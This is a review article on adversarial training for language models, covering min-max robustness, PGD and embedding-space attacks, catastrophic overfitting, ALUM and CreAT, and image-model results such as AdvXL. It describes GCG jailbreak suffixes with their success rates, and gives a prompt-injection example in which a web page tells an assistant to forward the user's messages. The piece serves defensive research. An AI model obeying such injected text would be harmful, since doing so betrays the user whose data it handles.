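# Adversarial training during the pre-training of language models: the case for it and the evidence so far

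## How language models are trained, and what adversarial training adds

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for inputs that the current model handles badly, and the model then learns from them. The method developed in image recognition, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier misidentify a picture. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, mostly use it at the end of training, when the model has already learned language and most of its knowledge. Adversarial pre-training applies the method earlier, during the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text.

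### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text. The loss measures how bad a prediction is, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An optimiser adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which documented its whole training process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pre-training uses most of the computation and gives the model most of its knowledge.

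Mid-training keeps the same objective but switches to a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. For the largest K2 model, this was about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of software agents at work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training. Continual pre-training, a related term, means giving an already pre-trained model more next-token prediction, which lets researchers experiment without the expense of a full pre-training run.

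The objective changes in post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they post-trained an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. For the 32-billion-parameter model, everything before post-training took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

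Models normally learn to refuse requests in those last days of training. After pre-training alone, a model has little tendency to decline a request for help with, say, fraud; it just continues the text in a likely way. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes the safeguards of chat models as relying on hand-crafted fine-tuning data and on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers.

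### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial input is one that a person or an algorithm has chosen to make the model fail. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user might add twenty odd-looking tokens to the end of the request. Jain and colleagues tested strings of this kind, which an algorithm named greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) had found by trial and error. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the forbidden answer, was 79% on Vicuna-7B and 96% on Guanaco-7B, the two open chat models on which the algorithm had tuned the strings, but 4% on ChatGLM-6B. Other jailbreaks are readable text. *MixAT* (2025) classes attacks that rephrase the whole request separately from attacks that change single tokens.

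The attacker in a prompt injection is usually someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model obeys because it receives the user's instructions and the page's text in one stream of tokens. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help, since the injected request may look harmless. An attack can also do more harm once the model can use tools. Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that a weakness in handling text then becomes a weakness in what the system does.

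### Training against the worst case

The standard formulation comes from work on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[M(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{with}\quad M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

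θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct answer. The examples come from the distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over it. L is the loss. An attacker may add a change δ to the input, chosen from a set 𝒮 of allowed changes, for instance all those that shift no pixel by more than a limit ε. M is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one example this way, and the goal of training is to find the weights that make the average of M as small as possible. If 𝒮 contains only zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token.

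This formula is appealing because it covers every change in 𝒮, including ones nobody has thought of. If the inner maximum is small, no attack within 𝒮 works. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that use changes outside 𝒮.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual approximation. It changes the input in small steps:

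$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The altered input after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter, and the sign function keeps only whether that value is positive or negative. If a step takes a pixel past the limit, the projection Π moves it back to the limit.

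Mądry and colleagues used the following settings on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with brightness running from 0 to 255 and ε set to 8. One training step on a photograph of a frog goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the limit, so that each pixel is at most 8 away from its true value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
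3. Move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and clip whatever now lies more than 8 from the original.
4. Repeat the gradient and the move until there have been seven moves.
5. Give the model the altered picture with its true label, "frog", and update the weights once to lower the loss on it.

Training then computes a new attack for the next batch of pictures, using the updated weights. The extra gradient computations make training several times slower. Random noise would take less computation, but it has much less effect. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so noise of the same size barely changes the loss.

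Danskin's theorem shows that lowering the loss on the altered picture also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Their CIFAR10 network correctly classified 87.3% of untouched pictures and 50.0% of pictures altered by the seven-step attack it had trained on.

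### Why text resists the method

Raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 still leaves a valid image, but text has no equivalent small change. Tokens 120 and 121 in a vocabulary may be unrelated, and there is no token between them. The gradient still gives a direction, but a small step in that direction doesn't lead to valid text, so an attacker who works in real text has to search through possible token sequences. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token suffixes.

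GCG makes the search feasible, though still slow. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, tries a sample of them, keeps the best, and repeats this hundreds of times. Jain and colleagues estimate that it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which develops a defence against prompt injection, reports that each GCG attack took minutes, and that a defence trained on a stock of these attacks learned to block them but not new ones. The attack success rate fell to 28% at best, then rose again.

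The set 𝒮 also doesn't carry over well from images to text. Limits on pixel changes make sense because the altered picture should look normal to a person. But nobody inspects most prompts, and Jain and colleagues observe that the only hard limit on an attacker is the length of text the model accepts.

Embedding-space attacks avoid the search problem by making tiny changes to token embeddings. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small) that represents the token in all later computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the attacked prompt as E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where E(vᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th token and every δᵢ has length at most ε. PGD then runs much as it does on pixels. Their training took 299 times less computation than an earlier method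 that generated GCG attacks during training.

Miyato and colleagues saw that if the limit ε on the perturbation's size is fixed, a model can make the perturbation harmless by growing very large embeddings, so they rescaled the embeddings to prevent this. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) applied the attack to next-token training of GPT-2 Small and instead set ε to 5 to 10% of the average embedding length.

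The shortcut is unrealistic, because a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and no user could type it. Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues trained chat models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on embedding attacks and found them substantially more resistant to attacks in real text, including GCG, though they tested on only 40 harmful requests. Miyato and colleagues now look too pessimistic in concluding that their method only made a classifier generalise better and was not a defence against attackers.

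Their attack aimed at a particular harmful answer, and the training pushed the model away from that answer and towards a refusal. Pre-training differs because raw text has no harmful answers marked. An attack during pre-training can instead raise the loss on the true next token, as Elimadi's does. Adversarial training in chat models transferred to jailbreaks, but it may not do so when the attack has this different target.

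### Catastrophic overfitting

Most of the extra computation goes to the attack, so taking one big step instead of several small ones reduces it, but this can leave the network defenceless against stronger attacks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR10 network on a one-step attack that started from the unaltered picture. The network classified 85.18% of clean pictures correctly, but 0.00% under a strong PGD attack. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Starting the step from a random point raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, but accuracy fell to zero again when the step was too large.

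*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines the failure as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training, rather than to the training data. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the weights drift into a state where the gradient no longer points towards damaging changes. The one-step attack follows that gradient, so it misses damaging changes that still exist. The collapse is abrupt and can't be seen in the training figures. In the 2021 experiments, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped at about the thirteenth pass through the data, just as accuracy under PGD crashed.

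Researchers can check an adversarially trained model by testing it with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Some loss of accuracy is normal. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a seven-step attack fell from 50.0% to 45.8% accuracy when they attacked it with twenty steps. A collapse is a much larger failure, and it can happen in language models too. Elimadi trained one from scratch against a one-step embedding attack and measured a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under ten-step PGD. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, so the model did far worse than guessing under the stronger attack. In the later runs, Elimadi trained with ten steps and accepted a model only if its losses under the one-step and ten-step attacks differed by no more than 0.10.

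### Three practices that sound alike

Adversarial pre-training runs an attack on the current model during pre-training or continual pre-training and trains the model on the result. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* with ALUM, an embedding-space method for text encoders. Elimadi also used adversarial pre-training on GPT-2 Small.

Safety pre-training changes the data but not the training procedure. Developers filter, rewrite or label the corpus, or add text about safe behaviour, and the model then learns to predict it in the usual way. No algorithm searches for the model's weak points. Training on a corpus with thousands of old jailbreaks and good replies to them would still count as safety pre-training, because those prompts were fixed in advance. Xhonneux and colleagues make the same distinction in fine-tuning, between training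 on data sets of ready-made attacks and training that adapts to the worst case for the model being trained.

Late-stage adversarial training attacks the model only after pre-training is over. Xhonneux and colleagues trained chat models this way, and *SecPO* (2026) uses the approach to defend against prompt injection, starting from a Llama model that already follows instructions.

### What "robust" has meant

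Studies of all these methods report gains in robustness, but they measure different things. Liu and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on test sets designed to be hard for language models, such as Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with misleading sentences added to the passages. The questions are fixed, not generated by attacking the model being tested. Elimadi measured how much GPT-2 Small's loss rises under a ten-step PGD attack. It rose by 1.642 for the ordinary model and by 0.362 for the most robust one. GPT-2 Small was not trained to refuse requests, so these figures don't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks. Studies of chat models measure how often attacks succeed, with a lower rate meaning a more robust model.

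A gain in one of these senses is weak evidence of a gain in another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested this on models that score and rank passages of text. Training against PGD or token-swapping attacks did not reliably protect these models from attacks that insert extra content into a passage.

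## The first tests on language models, 2019 to 2023

Researchers tried adversarial training on raw text more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They mostly wanted more accurate models, and only some looked at robustness.

### Recurrent networks in 2019

Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, worked with recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and predict the next. This was a common design for language models before it was replaced by transformers, the networks behind today's chat models. Recurrent networks overfitted badly, meaning they did much better on their training text than on new text, and the paper used adversarial training to narrow that gap.

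The network condenses the text so far into a vector h, and it has an output embedding wᵢ for every word i in the vocabulary. The larger the product of wᵢ and h, the more probable the word. The attacker may shift the correct word's embedding by a distance of at most ε, and the most damaging shift points directly away from h:

$$\delta_i^{*} = -\,\epsilon\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad (w_i+\delta_i^{*})^{\top}h = w_i^{\top}h - \epsilon\,\lVert h\rVert$$

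Adversarial training normally has to approximate the worst case, but here the formula gives it exactly and with almost no extra computation, because the attack affects only the network's last step. To predict the correct word under attack, the network has to score it higher than every other word by a margin. Wang and colleagues proved that a word can get the highest score under this attack only if its embedding lies more than ε from all the others, so training pushes the embeddings apart.

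The networks predicted new text better. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 65.80 to 61.56 on WikiText-2, a set of about 2 million words from Wikipedia, and from 33.0 to 31.6 on a set about fifty times larger. But the attack changes numbers inside the model that no user controls, and nobody tested the networks against an attacker. Both limits also apply to *Generative Adversarial Training Can Improve Neural Language Models* (Movahedi and Shakery, 2022), a small follow-up in which a second network learned to produce damaging changes to the input embeddings. Perplexity on a standard set of news text fell from 57.30 to 55.46.

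### ALUM and its smoothness term

In April 2020, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft published the first broad study of adversarial pre-training. They worked with BERT, a text encoder, which turns a passage into vectors and doesn't write replies. A small added layer uses the vectors to classify the passage or find an answer in it. In pre-training, BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides.

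ALUM, their method, adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\, l\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) \;+\; \alpha \max_{\delta}\, l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f(x;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

x stands for the embeddings of the passage, y for the hidden token, and f(x;θ) for the probabilities that the model gives to every token in the vocabulary. The first term is ordinary pre-training. In the second, the attacker looks for the small change δ that most alters the model's output, and α sets how heavily that alteration counts.

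The second term does not include the true token y. In the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker raises the loss on the correct answer. This makes sense for a photograph of a frog, which has one correct label, but a gap in a text often has several good answers. If the corpus has "She drank a cup of tea" and the last word is hidden, "coffee" would be just as good, yet training against a label-based attack would push the model to predict "tea" even under the worst-case attack. ALUM instead penalizes changes in the model's probabilities. If the model gave 40% to "tea" and 35% to "coffee" before the attack, it should give about the same afterwards. A model could satisfy this by giving the same output for every passage, but the first term rules that out.

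Liu and colleagues found this version better than the label-based one, especially where labels might be noisy. They set α to 10 for pre-training and 1 for fine-tuning, where people supply the labels, and reported that pre-training benefited from the larger value.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of passages and draw a random δ for their embeddings from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.00001.
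2. Run the model on the clean embeddings and on the shifted ones, and compute the loss between the two outputs.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to δ, multiply it by a step size of 0.001, and add the result to δ.
4. Clip every number in δ that now exceeds 0.00001 in either direction.
5. Repeat the attack K times. ALUM uses K = 1, so it moves on after a single pass.
6. Compute the gradient of the full objective with respect to the weights, with the ordinary loss counting once and the loss between the outputs counting ten times, and update the weights.

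The random start in the first step is essential. If δ were zero, the two outputs would be identical and the loss between them would be at its minimum, so the gradient would be zero and the attacker would have no direction to follow.

More attack steps would approximate the maximum better, but Liu and colleagues used one to save time. They report no check with a stronger embedding attack, although one-step attacks had led to catastrophic overfitting in image models.

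### What ALUM gained

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues pre-trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia for a million steps. They used the attack only in the last 500,000, again to save computation, so the experiment can't show whether an attack from the first step would have had a larger or smaller effect. For comparison, they trained two ordinary BERTs, one for a million steps and one for 1.6 million, which took about as long as the ALUM run. They then fine-tuned all three models in the same ordinary way for each test.

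| Test | BERT, 1 million steps | BERT, 1.6 million steps | ALUM, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| ANLI (accuracy) | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent (F1) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ANLI uses the same task, with examples that people wrote to fool a model, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage, and the F1 score measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct one. AddSent is the harder of two versions of Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the passages. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation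 of a short text.

Extra training alone accounted for much more of ALUM's gain over the standard BERT on the ordinary tests than on the hard ones. On SQuAD 1.1, for example, it gave about half the gain. On the hard tests, ALUM still beat the control that had the extra training, by 2.3 points on ANLI and 4.2 on AddSent. Its lead on ANLI shrank as the examples got harder, from 3.6 points in the first round to 1.3 in the third.

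In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in their language models, and they suggested two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Earlier studies of the loss in accuracy had mostly used labelled data, and training on raw text may avoid it. Small changes to embeddings may also stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do.

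The second experiment started from RoBERTa, an encoder with BERT's design that had already trained on about ten times as much text as BERT. Liu and colleagues trained it for another 100,000 steps with the attack, on a subset of the same text. ALUM raised the large version's MNLI score from 90.2 to 90.9, while the same number of ordinary steps raised it to 90.3.

Their most striking result is on ANLI, where the large RoBERTa's score rose from 49.7 to 57.0. This result is less certain than the BERT results because the 49.7 comes from the team that built ANLI, and there is no ANLI score for a RoBERTa given additional standard training. The gain was also smaller on the development set, which researchers use for tuning, at 4.0 points rather than 7.3.

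In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues used adversarial training at both stages, fine-tuning their adversarially pre-trained RoBERTa with SMART, an existing method that also penalises changes in the output under small shifts of the embeddings. This added 1.1 points on the ANLI development set, 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.4 on SNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another. So adversarial fine-tuning still helped after adversarial pre-training, and the benefits of the two may overlap only in part. But the comparison lacks a RoBERTa with adversarial fine-tuning alone, so it doesn't show how much adversarial pre-training helps a model that will also get adversarial fine-tuning.

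### A second trial, on medical text

Within months, a Microsoft team that included four of ALUM's authors reported a second set of results. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) introduced PubMedBERT, an encoder trained from scratch on 14 million abstracts of medical papers, and compared it with a version that had adversarial pre-training. The adversarial version's average score over thirteen data sets was slightly lower, at 80.77 compared with 81.16.

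The proposed explanation is that the attack helps most when the pre-training text is varied and unlike the later tasks, whereas PubMedBERT learned from abstracts and was tested mostly on them. ALUM's results fit this explanation. With pre-training on Wikipedia, ALUM raised BERT's score at finding disease names in medical abstracts from 84.6 to 86.9. On the same data set, the attack raised PubMedBERT's score only from 87.82 to 87.99.

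The fall in the average may be noise. It comes from two question-answering sets with only 500 and 140 test questions. Without them the average would have risen slightly, mainly because of a gain on a set with only 100 sentence pairs. The safest reading is that adversarial pre-training made no clear difference to this model.

### CreAT aims at the encoder

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed the next method, in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, after examining which part of the model the attacks were fooling. They first fine-tuned BERT with an ordinary PGD attack, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points on MNLI but lowered it by 3.4 on HellaSwag. They then measured how far the attack had moved the encoder's output vectors. On HellaSwag, it had moved them no more than random noise would, even though it had raised the loss more than any other method they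 tried, because it was mostly fooling the small classifying layer on top of the encoder.

This is a particular problem in pre-training. Developers throw away the layer that fills in hidden words before they fine-tune an encoder, and any robustness in that layer goes with it. CreAT, the method that Wu and colleagues proposed, therefore makes the attacker disturb the encoder as well:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; D\big[q(y|x),\,p(y|x+\delta,\theta)\big] \;-\; \tau\, S\big[h(x,\theta),\,h(x+\delta,\theta)\big]$$

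D measures how far the model's prediction p is from the correct answer q. S is the cosine similarity between the encoder's output vectors h before and after the attack. S is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and the attack is designed to lower it. The constant τ sets how much lowering S counts relative to raising D, and setting τ to zero gives the ordinary attack. The model then trains on an equal mix of clean and attacked passages. Unlike ALUM, CreAT uses the true label throughout.

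It also allowed much larger changes. Its limit on the whole perturbation was 0.1, while ALUM's, measured the same way for a 256-token passage, comes to about 0.004.

Wu and colleagues continued pre-training BERT for 100,000 steps on nearly 100 gigabytes of web text, with different attacks or none. On HellaSwag, the model scored 42.6 with ordinary training, 43.1 with a PGD attack and 43.8 with CreAT. The difference was larger on AdvGLUE, a collection of language tasks with altered words and sentences. The original BERT scored 35.4, the model with extra ordinary training 36.4, and the model trained with CreAT 39.1. The runs had the same number of steps, but an adversarial step takes more computation, so this control is weaker than the one for ALUM.

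AdvGLUE also gives the closest comparison of attacks during pre-training with attacks during fine-tuning. BERT scored 37.6 with FreeLB, which attacks the model only during fine-tuning, and 1.5 points higher with CreAT, which attacks it during pre-training. This suggests that earlier attacks help more, but the two methods used different attacks, and the CreAT model was also trained on far more text, which by itself added a point.

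After CreAT pre-training, the average AdvGLUE score of DeBERTa, a stronger encoder, rose from 59.1 to 61.1, but its score on one of the tasks fell from 78.9 to 72.0. Wu and colleagues did not report results for a DeBERTa given the same amount of extra ordinary training.

### How robust were these models?

Liu and colleagues open their paper with an attack by Di Jin and colleagues, now known as TextFooler, that cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 6.8% by replacing a few words in restaurant and business reviews. TextFooler searches for replacements that work on the particular model being attacked. Liu and colleagues did not test ALUM against it or any other attack of that kind. ALUM's robustness tests, like CreAT's, were fixed sets of difficult questions.

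Any improvement in reading ability helps on such sets. DeBERTa, with ordinary pre-training and no attacks, averaged 68.1 over the three rounds of ANLI in tests by Wu and colleagues, against 57.6 for the large RoBERTa with ALUM. That doesn't prove that DeBERTa resists attackers better. The compute-matched control shows that ALUM had an effect that extra training did not, but it may have improved BERT's reading ability rather than its resistance to attack.

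Adversarial SQuAD is the test closest to a present-day danger, prompt injection. Its misleading sentences are placed in a passage that the model has to read, much as a prompt injection is placed in a web page, although they contain no instructions. Even on this test, ALUM removed only a small part of the weakness. The control's score fell 33.4 points from the ordinary questions to the AddSent ones, and ALUM's fell 30.4.

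Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, ran a test close to the missing one. They fine-tuned BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using a smoothness term like ALUM's, and then tested the model against four word-swapping attacks. On one set of reviews the attacks succeeded 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 62.0% against plain BERT. On the other they succeeded 71.4% of the time, up from 63.8%. One of the attacks, TextFooler, succeeded more often against the smoothed model than against plain BERT on both sets. Training on real word swaps worked better, lowering the average success rate to between 49.2% and 59.5%, but it took many times longer.

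These models had the smoothness term only in fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show what ALUM's pre-training would have done. It does weaken the assumption that a model whose output is stable under tiny shifts of its embeddings will also be stable when someone changes the words. Xhonneux and colleagues later had more success training chat models on embedding attacks, but they wanted the models to avoid harmful answers, a much narrower aim than keeping every output the same.

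This early work did not address refusal. An encoder that sorts reviews or marks an answer in a passage does not write replies, so a jailbreak could not make it produce a harmful one.

### Little follow-up

Later researchers cited ALUM more than they extended it. Xhonneux and colleagues and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) both cite it along with SMART and FreeLB, but both papers deal with language models after pre-training. A survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), describes ALUM's gains in generalisation and robustness and lists adversarial training during pre-training as a direction for future research.

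In 2026, Elimadi brought adversarial training back to next-token training, taking the general form of the attack from Xhonneux and colleagues, who had used it on chat models. Elimadi used the actual next token as the training target, where ALUM had compared the model's outputs. ALUM's reason for comparing outputs still holds, since most sentences could continue in more than one way.

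## What image models showed, 2019 to 2025

Researchers took adversarial pre-training much further with images than with text. By 2024, one team had used adversarial training throughout the training of a billion-parameter image model on more than a billion images. Others compared starting adversarial training early with adding it later, though rarely under comparable conditions.

### Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

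Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) introduced adversarial pre-training for image classifiers in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, more than a year before ALUM. They trained a network against a PGD attack on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to the size of CIFAR10 pictures. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR10 for five passes through the data, still under attack. It classified 57.4% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 45.8% for a network trained adversarially for 100 passes on CIFAR10 alone. The two were equally accurate on clean pictures. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 24.3% to 33.5%.

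Much of the robustness transferred even when fine-tuning changed only the network's last layer, which gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR10. The transfer also depended little on having seen similar pictures, since removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR10 from pre-training lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by about one point.

However, the pre-trained network was trained on over twenty times as many images as the network it was compared with, so the 11.6-point gain can't all be attributed to the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pre-training without an attack gave no substantial robustness, but they left the model trained that way out of their main comparison.

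Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, included adversarial training in pre-training. They pre-trained networks on CIFAR10 images without their labels, using one of three tasks: find the patch that fills a gap, identify how far an image has been rotated, or put shuffled pieces in order. They then fine-tuned the networks on the same images with labels. The table gives percentage accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

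| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Gap | Rotation | Shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all layers | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, all layers | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, all layers | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, later layers only | 37.65 | 45.10 | 32.59 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, later layers only | 6.30 | 18.22 | 2.68 |
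| Adversarial | Ordinary, all layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network removed all the robustness. Adversarial fine-tuning restored it, but adversarial pre-training then made no clear difference. It helped slightly with one puzzle and hurt slightly with the other two. Chen and colleagues credit adversarial pre-training with a gain of up to 3.83 points and with halving fine-tuning time, but they are comparing it with no pre-training, and ordinary pre-training gave most of the same benefit.

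The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned briefly and at a low learning rate, while Chen and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes and started with a learning rate a hundred times higher, so the starting weights had more chance to stop mattering. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger comparison, which adversarially fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small data sets. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five passes, and again when it changed only the last layer. After 50 passes over all the weights, the best of them came ninth out of 80 combinations of network and training loss. The top combination used a network with ordinary pre-training, although on a larger set of images than the adversarially pre-trained networks had seen. The long fine-tuning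 also gave by far the best results overall, so adversarial pre-training looks most useful when long fine-tuning isn't practical.

Some researchers went further and called robust pre-training indispensable. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) found that methods which fine-tune only a few weights gave little or no robustness when they started from an ordinary model, even with adversarial training. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights, and in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* they traced much of the trouble to using a full-strength attack from the first step. This delayed learning of the new task, by some 30 passes through the data for pictures of aircraft, and longer delays went with worse final accuracy. When the team started with no attack and gradually raised its strength, one ordinary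 model's accuracy at recognising types of aircraft rose from 7.7% to 73.8% on clean pictures and from 4.8% to 32.0% on attacked ones. The schedule didn't always raise robustness at full attack strength. On dog breeds, the same model's accuracy under attack fell from 26.9% to 24.3%, while its clean accuracy rose by 11 points.

Adversarial pre-training may be useful even where nobody expects an attack. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained models were less accurate than standard models on ImageNet but often more accurate after fine-tuning on other tasks. ALUM's gains on ordinary language tests fit with this.

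### AdvXL

Until 2024, the most robust ImageNet models had about 200 million parameters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised that to one billion with a method named AdvXL, training on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. Their largest model classified 71.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, up from a previous best of 59.6%, under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 4 on the 255-point brightness scale. The model also beat earlier ones by about 13 points or more on two kinds of attack it had not trained against, in which the limit applies to the total change to the picture.

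Web pictures have no class labels, so AdvXL uses their captions. A frozen text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image model learns to give each picture a vector that matches its own caption's vector better than those of the other captions in the batch. The attack changes the pixels to worsen this match.

What made this affordable was a long, light first stage followed by a short, intensive second one. For the record model, they went as follows:

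1. The model trained on 5.12 billion pictures, so it saw each one about four times. The pictures measured only 84 by 84 pixels, and the attack took two steps.
2. The model then trained on 38.4 million pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and finally on 6.4 million of 336 by 336, with a three-step attack.

Small pictures save computation because the model, a vision transformer, cuts each picture into square patches and processes each patch as a token. With patches 14 pixels wide, an 84-pixel picture has 36 of them and a 224-pixel picture has 256. Using fewer attack steps also saves computation. The team estimated that full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Even with these savings, the model used about 15 times as much as the previous best model. Judging by the number of patches and attack steps, about nine-tenths of that went into the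 first stage.

To see what each stage contributed, the AdvXL team varied the training recipe on a much smaller model trained on ImageNet alone, and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 52.5% with both stages and 39.3% without the second. Using the same computation to lengthen the first stage was much less effective than adding the second. Shrinking the images in the first stage lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

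More surprisingly, a weak attack in pre-training was enough if a stronger one followed. Robust accuracy was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three attack steps in pre-training. With the same numbers of steps in the second stage, it was 50.6%, 52.3% and 52.5%.

The AdvXL experiments used at least one attack step in the first stage, so they don't show whether a first stage with no attack would have worked as well. Testing that would require an ordinary first stage followed by the same adversarial second stage, the comparison that removed the apparent benefit in the work of Chen and colleagues. More data and longer training clearly helped. One large design rose from 54.8% to 68.2% when it trained on web pictures as well as ImageNet, and on many more pictures overall. But an ordinary first stage might have benefited from those pictures too. AdvXL shows that adversarial pre-training can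 work at this scale, but not how much of the 71.0% came from attacking the model early.

### Hardening CLIP early or late

OpenAI's CLIP learns from captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors. It can then classify a picture by comparing the picture's vector with those of the class names, without training on those classes. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder. Two defences, TeCoA and FARE, briefly fine-tune the image encoder of an already trained CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures.

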